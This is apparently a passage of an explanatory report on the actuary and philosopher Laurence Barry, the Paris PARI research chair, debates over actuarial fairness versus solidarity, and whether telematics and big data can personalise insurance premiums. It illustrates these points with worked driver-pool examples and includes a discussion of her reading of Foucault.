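# Laurence Barry: actuary, philosopher of insurance and co-director of the Chaire PARI

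## Her career, the PARI programme and her book on Foucault

Laurence Barry is a trained actuary (a specialist in the mathematics of insurance) and a scholar of the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984). She and the sociologist Pierre François direct PARI, a Paris research programme on risk and uncertainty. There she studies how insurers set prices and how the sharing of losses changes when they know more about each customer.

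### How insurers price risk

Insurance rests on risk pooling (*mutualisation* in French), in which many people pay premiums that cover the losses of the few who suffer them. The core of the premium, called the "pure" premium, is the average loss the insurer expects, before expenses and profit. In the simplest case, this is the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost. Charpentier and Barry (2022) point out in *L'équité de l'apprentissage machine en assurance* that if insurers did not compete, they could charge everyone the average for the whole population.

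Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers. Half of them have a 5% chance each year of an accident costing 10,000 euros, and the other half have a 15% chance of the same accident. The insurer expects 25 accidents in the first half and 75 in the second, for total losses of a million euros. Spread evenly, that makes a premium of 1,000 euros. If the insurer can tell the two halves apart, it can instead charge each half its own average loss, 500 euros for the safer drivers and 1,500 for the riskier ones, which is called segmentation. The insurer collects the same million either way, but under the single price each low-risk driver pays 500 euros a year towards the losses of the high-risk half.

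That 500 euros gives a competitor room to offer a lower price. Suppose a second insurer can also tell the drivers apart and offers the safer ones a policy at 600 euros. If 250 of them accept, the first insurer keeps 750 customers, who pay 750,000 euros in total but have expected losses of 875,000. To break even, it has to raise its price to about 1,167 euros, which gives the remaining low-risk drivers a stronger reason to leave. Once they have all left, it insures only the 500 high-risk drivers and needs 1,500 euros from each, the same price it would have charged them if it had chosen to segment. The insurer loses money along the way through adverse selection, in which a uniform price drives low-risk customers to competitors and leaves the insurer with the high-risk ones.

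Most insurers segment their customers before this happens. Rémi Steiner, an engineer at a French government advisory council on the economy, writes in *Big data, pooling risks and exclusion in the insurance industry* (2018) that an insurer has to divide its customers finely enough to keep them from leaving, though each division reduces the pooling. This pressure comes from competition. If a single insurer covers everybody, or the law imposes the same price structure on all insurers, low-risk drivers can't find a cheaper price and the 1,000-euro premium can last.

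Segmentation still leaves a great deal to chance. Charpentier and Barry set this out with a formula in which Y is a person's loss over the year and θ is an ideal variable that would describe that person's risk completely. The total variance of losses then splits in two:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | θ]) + Var(Y − E[Y | θ])

The first term is the variation between people's expected losses, and policyholders bear it through their different premiums. The second is the luck that remains once everyone pays the right premium, and the insurer bears that. For the 1,000 drivers, assuming the two probabilities are all there is to know about them, the total variance is 9 million (in squared euros). The difference between the two halves accounts for 250,000 of it, under 3%. Even an insurer that sorts these drivers perfectly still pools nearly all of the uncertainty.

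In practice nobody knows θ. Actuaries approximate it with the data they can collect, such as age, place or type of vehicle. They may be able to separate people with one chance in 10,000 of dying this year from people with one chance in 1,000, but they cannot say who will die. Much of Barry's work on insurance concerns what changes, technically and politically, when insurers try to approximate θ for each individual.

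### Posts and training

Her earliest documented publications are about Foucault and digital media. In 2019 she published an article with Eran Fisher on how big data changed the way marketers think of an audience. Palgrave Macmillan published her book *Foucault and Postmodern Conceptions of Reason* in July 2020. The book was based on her thesis, which had the same title, according to the contributors' notes in *The Late Foucault* (2020), a collection edited by Faustino and Ferraro. Palgrave introduced her as a trained actuary and an associate lecturer at the Hebrew University who was researching big data in insurance at PARI.

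From then on PARI appears in all her affiliations, though the institution behind it varies. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (May 2022), which she wrote with Arthur Charpentier of the Université du Québec à Montréal, lists her under PARI and the Fondation Institut Europlace de Finance, the foundation that houses the programme. PARI's report for 2023, *Research Program Description*, names her and François as its scientific directors and lists her under CREST, a Paris research centre in economics and statistics. In December 2023 the author note to a summary of Barry and Charpentier's *Melting contestation* (2023) called her an independent actuary and a researcher at PARI, so she seems to have combined the directorship with self-employed work. By 2026 the foundation listed her under ENSAE Paris, the French graduate school of statistics and economics, although an earlier version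 of its *Risk Assessment and Regularization* had listed both directors under the foundation itself. Public sources do not identify the body that qualified her as an actuary, any insurer that employed her, the university that accepted her thesis or the year she joined PARI.

Much of her insurance research is joint work. She wrote with Sylvestre Frezal on what makes a premium fair, and with Charpentier on personal data and pricing algorithms.

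### The PARI programme

PARI stands for *Programme de recherche sur l'appréhension des risques et des incertitudes*, roughly "research programme on the understanding of risks and uncertainties". Its academic partners are ENSAE and Sciences Po, the Paris university of social sciences. The chair studies how regulation and technology change the way people perceive risk. It draws on sociology, political science and epistemology (the study of how knowledge is made and justified), whereas many other research chairs in Paris work on the mathematics of insurance.

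The first cycle ran from 2015 to 2018 and dealt with Solvency II, the European Union's rules on the capital insurers must hold against their risks. The second began in 2019 and was due to end in 2022, but the directors extended it to December 2023. It dealt with big data and whether the new methods of data analysis amounted to a paradigm shift for an industry that had relied on statistics since the early nineteenth century.

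Most of the work this report covers dates from that second cycle. One line of research was historical, on how earlier technologies had changed pricing when they were new and how insurers and regulators had coped. It drew partly on archives of the mutual insurer Groupama that no historian had used before. Another line was ethical. The directors wrote that pooling a large population creates a sense of shared fate in the face of accidents, and they wanted to know what happens to fairness when the insurer scores individuals instead. More basically, they questioned what a probability attached to one person means, if it means anything. The last line took the commercial logic to its limit. If an insurer could predict individual accidents, the population would divide into people who will have one and people who will not, and insurance would have no purpose. Well before that point, high-risk people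 might face premiums so high that they went without cover.

The 2023 report lists Charpentier on the team alongside Cyril Benoît, a researcher at Sciences Po who published that year on the financialisation of healthcare systems, and Julien Caranton, who wrote a working paper on the deregulation of French car insurance between the 1960s and the 2000s. Chloé Bérut, a postdoctoral researcher, traced the opening of French health data from 1990 to 2020. Barry's work that year included an article on natural-disaster insurance and a conference paper in Bologna on the effect of rational choice theory, the economists' model of self-interested decision-makers, on insurance. François spoke at the same conference under the title "The old regime (of mutualisation) and the revolution (of big data)".

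Insurers fund the programme. The sponsors of its second cycle were Generali, Groupama, MGEN, Thélem Assurances, the reinsurer CCR and the actuarial firm Addactis. According to the report, the programme chose to study car, health and natural-catastrophe insurance "in accordance with our sponsors", so the funders had some say over which markets the researchers examined. The report contains no similar statement about the conclusions, and the published work is often uncomfortable for the industry. Barry and Charpentier, for example, hold that a pricing system should be transparent enough for people to challenge it, and they raise the possibility of keeping the old printed tariff tables for that reason. Still, the programme depends on insurers for money and archives, which gives it reasons to stay on good terms with them.

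The current cycle started on 15 December 2023 and ends on 31 December 2026. According to Institut Europlace de Finance's *Risk Assessment and Regularization*, it now covers climate risk as well as big data, along with newer hazards such as cyber risk and those of the sharing economy, in which people pay to use things they do not own. MAIF and the insurance arm of the banking group BPCE have joined as partners, and CCR and Thélem remain. Charpentier's site, Freakonometrics, lists him as a co-principal investigator of the chair since 2024, and in September 2026 he gave a PARI seminar on how to measure pooling. The Institut Louis Bachelier, the Paris finance-research network to which the foundation belongs, has scheduled PARI's annual conference for 15 December 2026. As of early December, neither organisation had posted a renewal.

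### Foucault and the government of conduct

Foucault held a chair at the Collège de France in Paris from 1970 until his death in 1984. In 1976 he published the first volume of a *History of Sexuality*, which dealt with modern power, and announced several more that never appeared. Eight years later he published two volumes about ancient Greece and Rome and the "care of the self", the exercises by which people then shaped their own lives. This change of subject long puzzled his readers. He had lectured throughout the interval, but editors began to publish the lectures only in 1997 and finished in 2015.

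In *Foucault and Postmodern Conceptions of Reason* (2020), Barry argues that the lectures of 1978 and 1979 connect Foucault's earlier diagnosis of modernity to his later turn to the Greeks. The earlier diagnosis, for which he was famous, was bleak: institutions such as the prison and sciences such as psychiatry trap people in their habits of thought as well as in their behaviour. On her account, he revised it in those two years by redescribing modern power as governmentality, his term for ways of governing people by shaping the conditions in which they choose, including through statistics. He then studied neoliberalism as a case of it. Barry argues that the turn to the Greeks continues the revised diagnosis, because Foucault was looking for a kind of autonomy that people could still have under this sort of power. She concludes that the late Foucault offers a postmodern conception of reason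 and "not a destruction of reason", provided that postmodernity is understood as the use of reason to examine critically the norms people live by.

Her chapter in *The Late Foucault* gives the argument in more detail and centres on a distinction that an actuary would notice. Up to 1978 Foucault had mostly contrasted two kinds of rule. A law states what is forbidden and permits everything else, whereas a disciplinary norm, of the kind found in a barracks or a school, prescribes what people must do and forbids the rest. In 1978 he added the statistical norm, which starts from the distribution of people's actual behaviour and tries to shift it, without forbidding or prescribing anything. Driving can illustrate all three, though the example is not Foucault's. A speed limit is a law, and an instructor who drills a learner in the order of checking mirrors is applying a discipline. A ministry uses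 a statistical norm when it accepts that there will be some thousands of crashes a year and adjusts road design and fuel tax to reduce the number, without giving orders to any particular driver.

In the 1979 lectures, Foucault describes a change in the role of law. Under a liberal government, law sets the rules of a game in which individuals make their own decisions, and it leaves the individual alone. Foucault did not consider such individuals simply free, and he called economic man, the person who responds predictably to incentives, "eminently governable". Barry suggests that this left him asking what binds people to the way they are governed if nobody is giving orders. From 1980 onwards, he answered that truth binds them. People constitute themselves as subjects by declaring what they are, in confession or before a court. He called this truth-telling "veridiction", in contrast to the "jurisdiction"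 of laws and commands.

Her neatest evidence is that Foucault interpreted one episode of Homer in two different ways. In a chariot race, Antilochus passes Menelaus by a trick at a narrow point in the road. Menelaus challenges him to swear an oath that he did nothing wrong, and Antilochus declines. In 1971 Foucault read this as a story in which truth comes out of a fight, and whoever swears puts himself in the hands of unpredictable gods. In 1981 he argued almost the opposite, that the race should have displayed a ranking of heroes everyone already knew. Antilochus had obscured that ranking, and by declining the oath he let it show again. Foucault now treated truth as something people make manifest and bind themselves to, rather than as a weapon.

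The two readings establish that Foucault changed his mind between 1971 and 1981, but not that the lectures of 1978 and 1979 caused the change, and Barry herself writes "I suggest" at this step. Two other scholars she discusses make the dating less secure. Arnold Davidson finds confession already at the centre of the 1976 volume. Barry replies that confession there only produces a subject under someone else's power, and that the idea of a person actively making himself a subject came later. Daniele Lorenzini thinks that even the lectures of 1970–71 treat scientific truth as one historical form of truth among others, a view that Barry reserves for the later Foucault. If Lorenzini is right, the 1978 and 1979 lectures changed less in Foucault's thinking than Barry suggests.

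Faustino and Ferraro describe a more hostile reading, in which critics saw Foucault's turn to antiquity as a break in his thought that made him a spokesman for individualism or even neoliberalism. Barry's account leaves little room for this reading, since she thinks he turned to the Greeks because of what he had found in neoliberal government. The two editors agree with her at least that the published lectures resolve much of the apparent contradiction.

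The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's objection is harder to answer. He charged Foucault with making truth depend on power, which would leave a critic of power with no basis for the criticism. Barry responds that by 1980 Foucault had come to say that power depends on displays of truth, though he did not assume that the truths displayed were objectively valid. This concedes only part of what Habermas wanted, because he was asking for a standard by which to judge those truths. Barry appeals to a critical reason that examines norms, but this is an activity, and it is unclear whether an activity can supply the standard.

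An actuary can use the idea of governmentality without settling these disputes. When an insurer raises a driver's premium from 1,000 euros to 1,500, the price influences whether the driver pays, sells the car or moves to an address with a lower tariff, though the insurer has forbidden nothing. The price also depends on placing the driver in the 15% class, and somebody decided that such a class exists. Charpentier and Barry stress that the actuary's work long began with choosing variables, before any calculation, and that this choice treated people in each class as the same by ignoring their other differences. They call the quantification of risk a political act as well as a technical one, because insurance does much to open or close people's opportunities in industrial societies.

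Barry had extended the idea to digital technology in *The rationality of the digital governmentality* (2019), an article that appeared online in January 2020. Barry argues that statistics used to serve the management of populations, and that predictive analytics now applies that management to one person at a time. Like discipline, this reaches the individual, but it works through constant prompts fitted to a statistical profile rather than a common rule. Barry and Fisher had made a related observation about marketing in *Digital audiences and the deconstruction of the collective* (2019), where they wrote that firms study and manage single online actions much as economists treat the aggregates of a whole economy.

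The article on digital governmentality goes further and argues that digital power manages impulses and desires, so the rational chooser of liberal theory no longer has a role. That fits an advertising feed better than an insurance policy. A discount for careful driving is offered to someone who can work out what it is worth, so in this respect car insurance still looks more like the liberal government of Foucault's 1979 lectures than the digital kind Barry describes.

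## What makes an insurance premium fair

An insurer that charges one driver 500 euros and another 1,500 will usually defend both prices by saying that each driver pays the expected cost of their own risk. Actuaries call this view actuarial fairness. The philosopher Xavier Landes, in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, describes it as the demand that premiums match people's expected losses as closely as possible. On the rival view, solidarity, a group may share its losses even when it knows that some members are riskier than others, so all 1,000 drivers in the earlier example could fairly pay 1,000 euros each. Frezal and Barry (2020), in *Fairness in uncertainty*, argue that actuarial fairness rests on a confusion, because the expected cost being the right number for the insurer does not make it the fair price for the customer.

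### Randomness and heterogeneity

Sylvestre Frezal founded PARI and was still its co-director in 2017. By early 2020 he was a director at the French insurance group Covéa. The distinction behind his article with Barry comes from his own earlier work, including the 2016 PARI paper *Alea and Heterogeneity*.

Frezal (2017), in *Re-Think the Risk*, gives the example of an insurer with 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 will develop cancer. The insurer does not know which ones, but it knows roughly how many, and its costs depend only on the total. Frezal calls this heterogeneity, meaning that outcomes differ between customers but their sum is predictable. A customer who signs the same contract has only one life, in which they will either develop cancer or not. Frezal calls this randomness (*aléa* in French). He compares the contract to a glacier, which is a slow fluid for the geologist and a solid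 for the climber.

He goes further and argues that an expected value has no meaning in a random situation. He says nobody can explain it without asking the listener to imagine the situation repeated many times, and for the customer it will not be repeated.

Insurers face randomness too, such as when they choose investments or prepare for rare disasters. Frezal (2020), in *Solvabilité 2*, reports that methods the European regulator used gave risk estimates that differed by a factor of almost ten on the same data, while the branches of insurance they were meant to compare differed by a factor of about two. He likens this to flying an airliner with an altimeter that may be off by 50 kilometres. In a 2017 working paper, he and Barry had argued that using such models shifts decisions, unnoticed, to experts who are not accountable for them. François and Frezal (2018), in *Instituer l'incohérence*,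 trace how the habit of treating the two situations alike spread to insurance from banks and financial markets, first through the valuation of insurers in mergers in the late 1990s and then through the Solvency II rules.

### From the average to the individual price

Frezal and Barry apply the distinction to prices. The 500 euros quoted to a driver in the 5% class is an average, so it describes the class. The insurer covers the whole class and pays about 500 euros per driver, but a single driver costs it either nothing or, in a year with an accident, 10,000 euros. Frezal and Barry accept that the average is a sound basis for the insurer's business. They dispute that it follows from what the insurer needs to collect per driver that this driver ought to pay the same amount.

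The insurer's position does differ from the customer's, but the difference is one of degree. For one driver in the 5% class, the standard deviation of the year's cost is about 2,180 euros, more than four times the average. For an insurer, it is about 97 euros per driver with 500 such drivers and about 10 euros with 50,000, assuming that accidents happen independently. A small insurer, or one whose customers all live on the same flood plain, is closer to the customer's position than Frezal's example suggests.

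A driver belongs to many classes at once, which is a problem for anyone who defends actuarial fairness by saying that the 5% belongs to the driver as well as to the class. Frezal lists questions an insurer could ask about a customer's chance of cancer, from age and weight to postcode, mobile phone use and DNA. If the insurer used all the answers, the customer would be unique and there would be no population from which to calculate a probability. Somebody has to decide which answers to ignore, and Frezal calls that a qualitative judgement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds that nobody can test whether a premium matches an individual's risk, because an insurer can only estimate a person's risk as a member of some class.

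However, this reasoning also counts against the uniform price. No driver ever costs 1,000 euros either, and that figure is an average over a group somebody chose. Frezal and Barry's argument therefore removes a reason to think 500 euros is the fair price, but it gives no reason to prefer 1,000. They say they want to bring the debate back to the solidarity on which insurance depends, and for that they need a moral argument about who should share losses with whom.

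### How ideas of fairness changed

Part of their case is that people's ideas of a fair premium have historically depended on what insurers could know. Barry develops this argument in *Insurance, Big Data and Changing Conceptions of Fairness* (2020). At first, insurers could measure losses across a population but assumed that nobody could know what would happen to an individual. This shared ignorance made it natural to share the losses. As insurers learned more, they sorted customers into classes whose members they treated as alike, and eventually began to look at individual behaviour.

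Barry draws her evidence from the proceedings of the Casualty Actuarial Society, the American professional body for actuaries who work on car, home and similar insurance. She finds that its members slowly came to accept, over the twentieth century, that a premium should be scientifically adjusted to a person's actual risk. Barry argues that this undoes the older idea of fairness as solidarity, and that big data has taken the change further. Insurers now aim to predict a score for each person, and "the correctness of a computation" replaces fairness.

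The proceedings show how American actuaries justified their prices to each other. They are weaker evidence that knowledge caused the change, because insurers were also competing for low-risk customers, which gave them a reason both to collect data and to describe the resulting prices as fair. Parts of the idea are also much older. In a history of actuarial fairness, Heras, Pradier and Teira trace the rule that people with the same risk should pay the same price to an Aristotelian principle of justice in exchange, which scholars formalised in the sixteenth century. If they are right, the actuaries Barry studied inherited the rule and added the ambition to apply it to a single person.

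### The case for the expected cost

Frezal's claim that an expected value means nothing for a single event goes too far. Standard decision theory applies probabilities to one-off choices without imagining any repetition. Suppose a driver has 20,000 euros in savings and regards each halving of them as an equally serious loss (economists call this logarithmic utility). If the driver has a 5% chance of losing 10,000 euros, full cover is worth buying at any price up to about 680 euros. With a 15% chance, the limit is about 1,975 euros. The probability therefore matters even to someone who will face the event only once. The same calculation supports a weaker version of the argument in *Fairness in uncertainty*. In the 5% case, driver and insurer both gain at any price between 500 euros, the expected loss, and 680 euros, and the theory gives no reason to call 500 the fair price.

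Frezal also objects that no outcome can prove such a probability wrong. A forecast of a 30% chance of recession fits either outcome. But a long series of forecasts can be proved wrong. If 15% of the drivers an insurer has rated at 5% have accidents, its rating is wrong. Frezal anticipates this reply and answers that the comparison again depends on the class. An insurer that rates all 1,000 drivers at 10% passes the test when 100 of them have accidents, and so does one that rates half at 5% and half at 15%. However, the second insurer predicts better and can take the first one's low-risk customers. The choice of classes is therefore less arbitrary than Frezal implies, though someone still has to decide how fine they should be.

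The more familiar defence of actuarial fairness is that it avoids subsidies between customers. *Better Together?* (2021) explains that supporters of the two views agree on the total an insurer must collect and disagree only on how to divide it. If one customer pays less than their expected cost, another has to pay more, as the low-risk drivers do at a uniform 1,000 euros. Insurance Europe (2022), which represents the industry, warns that people in good health will not buy cover at a price that ignores health, a problem known as adverse selection. The driver with 20,000 euros in savings would also go without cover at 1,000 euros if the law allowed it.

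The size of the subsidy, however, depends on how the insurer classifies drivers. Suppose the insurer discovers that its low-risk drivers are two equal groups, one with a 2% chance of an accident and the other with 8%. A driver in the 2% group who seemed to be paying exactly the expected cost, 500 euros, turns out to be overpaying by 300, although neither the driving nor the price has changed. Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, argue that the complaint about subsidies can be made equally well with any other estimate of risk, so it cannot show that expected losses are the right measure.

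Pooling can also lower total premiums. *Better Together?* examines premiums that include a margin against insolvency, which the literature on fairness had overlooked. Suppose premiums must cover the losses in 199 years out of 200, the level of safety that Solvency II uses. Insured separately, the 500 low-risk drivers would need to pay about 750 euros each, and the 500 high-risk drivers about 1,910. In a single pool, the two groups need about 90,000 euros less altogether, because a bad year for one group is often an ordinary year for the other. Both groups can therefore pay less than they would separately, even if the low-risk drivers pay slightly more than their share. A uniform price, however, would be about 1,240 euros, more than the low-risk drivers would pay separately. The saving per person is also small for an insurer with millions of customers.

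### A price both sides accept

Heras and colleagues propose a third standard. They follow the economist Robert Sugden, who holds that people are the best judges of their own interests and that a rule is fair if it is in each person's interest to accept it, provided everyone else does. They conclude that any insurance price is fair if both sides agree to it when they are equally uncertain about the insured event and have shared what they know. Their model comes from the seventeenth-century French jurist Jean Domat, who described a group of childless friends paying into a fund for the dowries of any daughters they might have. Some may have only sons and get nothing back, but the agreement is fair because none of them could know that when they joined.

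The article is a reply to Landes, who doubts that customers can make such agreements when they cannot estimate their own risks. Heras and colleagues answer that experts' estimates are partly conventions. Forecasts of Japanese women's life expectancy in 2070, for example, differ by 11 years. Regulators stop insurers from straying too far from one another's estimates and decide which data they may use, so customers only need to compare offers. Heras and colleagues also consider the argument that pricing by expected losses keeps an insurer solvent, and reply that this gives no guidance to a customer who will sign only a few contracts in a lifetime. Frezal and Barry make the same distinction between insurer and customer, but they defend solidarity, whereas Heras and colleagues leave the price to the two parties.

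This can lead to harsh results. Ed Stein, an American, chose a subsidised private health plan at 65 instead of traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older people. At 72 he had cancer, and his plan offered no good local specialist. He could hardly return to traditional Medicare with affordable extra cover, because the insurers selling that cover have to accept everyone on equal terms only during the first six months. Heras and colleagues hold that his exclusion was fair if he had understood the uncertainties at 65, whereas a defender of solidarity would start from his need for treatment.

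Car insurance fits Heras and colleagues' model poorly. European Union law requires drivers to insure against the harm they do to others, so they can turn down one insurer but not all of them. The insurer and the driver may be equally unsure whether the driver will crash, but the insurer knows far more about the odds. The article's best example of an agreement without this gap in knowledge is the *osotua* of the Maasai, in which two herders who can see each other's cattle promise to help each other after a drought or other misfortune, with no debt to repay. In a commercial market, Heras and colleagues rely on the state to punish fraud and make contracts clear, so the fairness of the price depends heavily on how well the regulator does its job.

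### Solidarity in disaster insurance

Natural disasters test these ideas in a market where losses occur together and many customers can do little to reduce their risk. Charpentier, Barry and James note in *Insurance against natural catastrophes* that insurers long considered flood losses uninsurable but can now assess them with some precision. When premiums are based on that risk, cover becomes too expensive for some of the people who need it.

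Chalkias, Jarzabkowski and colleagues (2025), in *That's Not Fair! Navigating the Duality of Fairness in Insurance*, studied one response, a national insurance pool they call Fair Inc. It was set up because more frequent extreme weather and better models were pricing a growing number of homeowners out of the market. Insurers still sell and service every policy, but they can pass the homes they consider high-risk to the pool, which reimburses them for the claims. The owners of these homes pay a premium capped according to the property's type and value, and a small levy on all policyholders covers the difference. The pool is temporary and also promotes protection against disasters while it operates. When it closes, the market is supposed to return to prices based on risk.

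Other researchers often place solidarity and actuarial fairness at opposite ends of a scale. The Swiss cantonal schemes are at the solidarity end, since all homeowners pay a flat rate whatever their exposure. Chalkias and colleagues, who cite Frezal and Barry in defining actuarial fairness, argue that Fair Inc. has to work with both principles at once. The levy spreads losses across the country, while insurers use detailed risk models to choose which homes to transfer. Owners whose homes would have been unaffordable to insure under those models can therefore get a subsidy with their help.

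That complicates Barry's history. In her account, better knowledge of individual risk erodes solidarity, and it did so when insurers raised their prices. But the government and the industry then used that knowledge to organise a new form of solidarity, so the knowledge did not determine what people should pay.

Chalkias and colleagues based their account on 69 interviews over four years, 38 with people at Fair Inc. and the rest with insurers, brokers, officials and others who worked with it. They did not interview the homeowners who pay the levy or receive the subsidy, so the study is better evidence of how an organisation manages the two principles than of whether the public accepts the result. Earlier surveys they review suggest that many people hold a position between the two principles. People's judgements depend on whether a rating factor discriminates, whether it has a causal link to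 losses and whether the customer can control it. Institut Louis Bachelier's *A three-pillar governance framework for fair insurance pricing* (2025) presents a PARI working paper by Charpentier, Olivier Côté and Marie-Pier Côté that also considers causation and treats it, actuarial fairness and solidarity as complementary.

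## Whether personal data can replace risk pooling

Frezal and Barry object to actuarial fairness because a premium reflects the risk of a class rather than of any one person. Their objection would be much weaker if insurers could measure each person's own risk. Barry examined that possibility with the mathematician Arthur Charpentier. The two published together from 2020 to 2023, starting with an article on whether insurers could use big data to set a personal price for each driver.

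### The promise of a personal price

*Personalization as a promise* (Barry and Charpentier, 2020) begins with the point that insurance and statistics both involve viewing a population as a whole, which reveals regularities that nobody can see in a single life.

Personalisation starts from the individual instead. Actuaries used to work from questionnaires, so they had to decide in advance what to ask. Telematics devices record a car's position, speed and acceleration almost continuously, and a machine-learning model can select the useful variables automatically. In their 2022 paper on fairness, Barry and Charpentier treat as utopian the claim that algorithms can now make decisions about individuals instead of relying on crude averages, as older methods did.

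The promise also appealed to people's sense of fairness. In 2011 the European Union's highest court ruled that insurers could not set prices by sex, and the reinsurer Munich Re saw the ruling as a boost for telematics, which could reward better drivers of either sex. Meyers and Van Hoyweghen, whom Barry and Charpentier cite, studied a telematics product and found that it presented risk as an individual choice rather than as an uncertainty that customers pool.

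In 2022, looking back on their 2020 article, Barry and Charpentier wrote that insurers' pricing models had not changed significantly and that no new products had got beyond pilots. They described their analysis as a study of what the new models make possible.

### How much better prediction would change

How far personal pricing could go in principle depends on the split of the variance from the earlier driver example. In the 2022 paper, Barry and Charpentier write it in an equivalent form:

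Var[Y] = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

The first term is the average variance of losses among people with identical risk. This variance is due to luck and stays with the insurer. The second term is the variance of pure premiums across policyholders, who carry it themselves.

The variance in accident costs is 4,750,000 among drivers with a 5% chance of a 10,000-euro accident and 12,750,000 among those with a 15% chance. The insurer still bears the average of the two, 8,750,000. The two groups' premiums, 500 and 1,500 euros, each differ from the overall average by 500 euros. The square of that difference, 250,000, is the remaining 2.8% of the total variance of 9,000,000.

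Premiums are three times as high for one half of the drivers because they crash three times as often. Sorting the drivers hardly changes the uncertainty, because accidents are rare in both halves and a 10,000-euro crash costs far more than either premium. The standard deviation falls only from 3,000 euros to about 2,958.

This result depends on looking at a single year. If the drivers kept the same risks for 20 years, much of the luck would average out, while the difference between the two premiums would add up to 20,000 euros. The classes would then explain about 36% of the variance in total losses, far more than in one year.

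Now suppose telematics shows that, of the 500 drivers in the 15% class, 400 have a 5% chance of an accident, like the safer half, and 100 have a 55% chance. The table compares this level of prediction with cruder prediction and with perfect prediction.

| What the insurer can tell apart | Premiums in euros | Variance explained | Variance left to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 for everyone | 0 | 9,000,000 |
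| The 5% and 15% halves | 500 or 1,500 | 250,000 (2.8%) | 8,750,000 |
| 900 drivers at 5% and 100 at 55% | 500 or 5,500 | 2,250,000 (25%) | 6,750,000 |
| Exactly who will crash | 0 or 10,000 | 9,000,000 (100%) | 0 |

High-risk people can lose their cover while insurers still have plenty of uncertainty to pool. With the sharper prediction, premiums fall from 1,500 euros to 500 for 400 drivers and rise to 5,500 for 100. Three quarters of the variance is still luck. On the assumptions used earlier, a driver with 20,000 euros in savings and a 55% risk would gain from cover at any price up to about 6,340 euros. But paying 5,500 euros a year out of those savings would use them up in less than four years.

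Cevolini and Esposito (2025) point out in *Does Proactivity Affect Insurance Solidarity and Individual Responsibility?* that insurers want better predictions but not perfect ones, because insurance would lose its purpose if prediction were perfect.

BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, says that more precise premiums generally help the balancing of risks among policyholders rather than harm it. In the driver example, the insurer still pools 97% of the variance after sorting everyone into two classes, so pooling can continue under quite different prices. This partly supports BaFin's view. It also counts against *The uncertain element*, which cites Barry and Charpentier's 2020 article, among others, for the view that personalised pricing will probably never be feasible, partly because it contradicts basic mechanisms of insurance.

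Personal prices do threaten one kind of solidarity. Cevolini and Esposito borrow a distinction between three kinds from Lehtonen and Liukko. Under "chance solidarity", people pay according to their own likelihood of loss and share only the losses due to chance. Under "subsidising risk solidarity", everyone pays the same whatever their risk class, and under "subsidising income solidarity", the better-off pay more. Charging low-risk drivers 500 euros and high-risk drivers 1,500 preserves chance solidarity but abolishes the subsidy between risks. That subsidy involves only 2.8% of the variance, but it is worth 500 euros a year to each high-risk driver.

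### What insurers did with telematics

In a typical telematics policy, a box in the car or an app on the driver's phone records braking, acceleration and speeding, and software turns the record into a score. Cevolini and Esposito (2022), in *From Actuarial to Behavioural Valuation*, describe how insurers combine this score with the customer's ordinary actuarial score to set the price or grant extra rewards. The driver's class therefore still matters. Drivers who score well usually get discounts, vouchers or cashback. Those who score badly get no reward, but their premium does not rise unless national rules allow it.

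For their 2025 article, Cevolini and Esposito conducted eight interviews in 2020 and 2021 and twelve more in 2023 and 2024, and analysed data from an insurer that sells a telematics policy. They found that private and public insurers still calculated premiums mainly from variables such as age, occupation and place of residence. Insurers had at first been excited about exact personal premiums, but soon realised that these would undermine pooling. The insurers became more interested in coaching, in which an app gives drivers feedback on their habits to reduce accidents. Cevolini and Esposito say it is unclear whether people follow the advice for long.

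French insurers tried using big data to price car insurance and gave up. In *The revolution that did not happen*, François and Voldoire (2022) consider three explanations: organisational and cognitive inertia, moral or political reluctance, and deliberate strategy. They find that moral or political reluctance played only a secondary role. The insurers all concluded from their experiments that the change would not be profitable in the short or medium term, partly because it was so hard to fit into their organisations, and an unspoken consensus formed to keep the old business model.

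If that is right, French drivers kept their broad pools mainly because personal pricing was unprofitable, rather than because of insurers' commitment to solidarity. That would make the consensus fragile. An insurer that found a cheap way to identify the 400 misclassified drivers in the example could draw them away with a 600-euro policy, and adverse selection would push its competitors to follow. This is easier to imagine now than in the 2010s because a phone app costs less than a box in the car.

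Charpentier and Vamparys (2025) ask in the subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence and Personalization of Insurance* whether personalisation has failed or is merely late, and they list eight obstacles to it. One is the collective nature of insurance. Four lie largely with insurers: entrenched beliefs, difficulties in collecting and using the data, limited interest in new models, and inertia. The other three are customers' reluctance to use connected devices, the difficulty of explaining complex models, and ethical and social objections to highly individual prices. Most of these obstacles could weaken as insurers change their habits and data get cheaper. Only the collective nature of insurance looks permanent, though as the driver example shows, it leaves room for a great deal of segmentation.

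In *The Old Regime (of Mutualisation) and the Revolution (of Big Data)*, François uses history to challenge talk of a revolution. He borrows from Tocqueville, who found deep continuities beneath the French Revolution. François argues that insurers were trying to individualise risk long before big data, and that their attempts to do it with big data have so far been inconclusive.

These studies agree, but they are not independent. François directs PARI with Barry, and Charpentier and Vamparys first published their article as a PARI working paper in 2023. When Barry and Charpentier wrote in 2022 that little had changed, they cited their own earlier article and François and Voldoire's. Cevolini and Esposito cite the same two works but also did their own interviews, so their study is the most useful outside confirmation.

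Reports from 2026, mainly from the trade, suggest that the data are spreading. WSOC TV's *Is your car sharing your data with insurers?* (2026), a story from the comparison site The Zebra, reports that many vehicles send driving data to insurers, often without the driver's consent, and that lawsuits have followed. Recamara (2026), in *Most US drivers think they're safer than average, survey finds*, describes a survey linked to the telematics company Arity, in which 89% of drivers said they would share their data to save money and 82% admitted to risky habits. Drivers who say they would share their data may not buy a policy that uses it. Those who think they are safer than average presumably expect a discount, and an insurer cannot give one to nearly everybody unless accidents fall.

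Swift (2026), in *Ageas motor head unconvinced telematics improves behaviour*, reports that senior motor underwriters in Britain disagreed about whether telematics improves driving. Customers also resist it. Bill Powers, the head of the telematics company CMT, complains in Insurance Business' *Telematics has a trust problem, and it isn't the technology* (2026) that people happily share their location with food apps but object when an insurer wants to score them. *Distrust in digital insurance* (2025) offers the explanation that digital products create new insecurities by requiring policyholders to trust more parties than before. This is weak evidence about prices, but it suggests that data collection is becoming less of an obstacle while customers remain reluctant.

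### Who shares with whom

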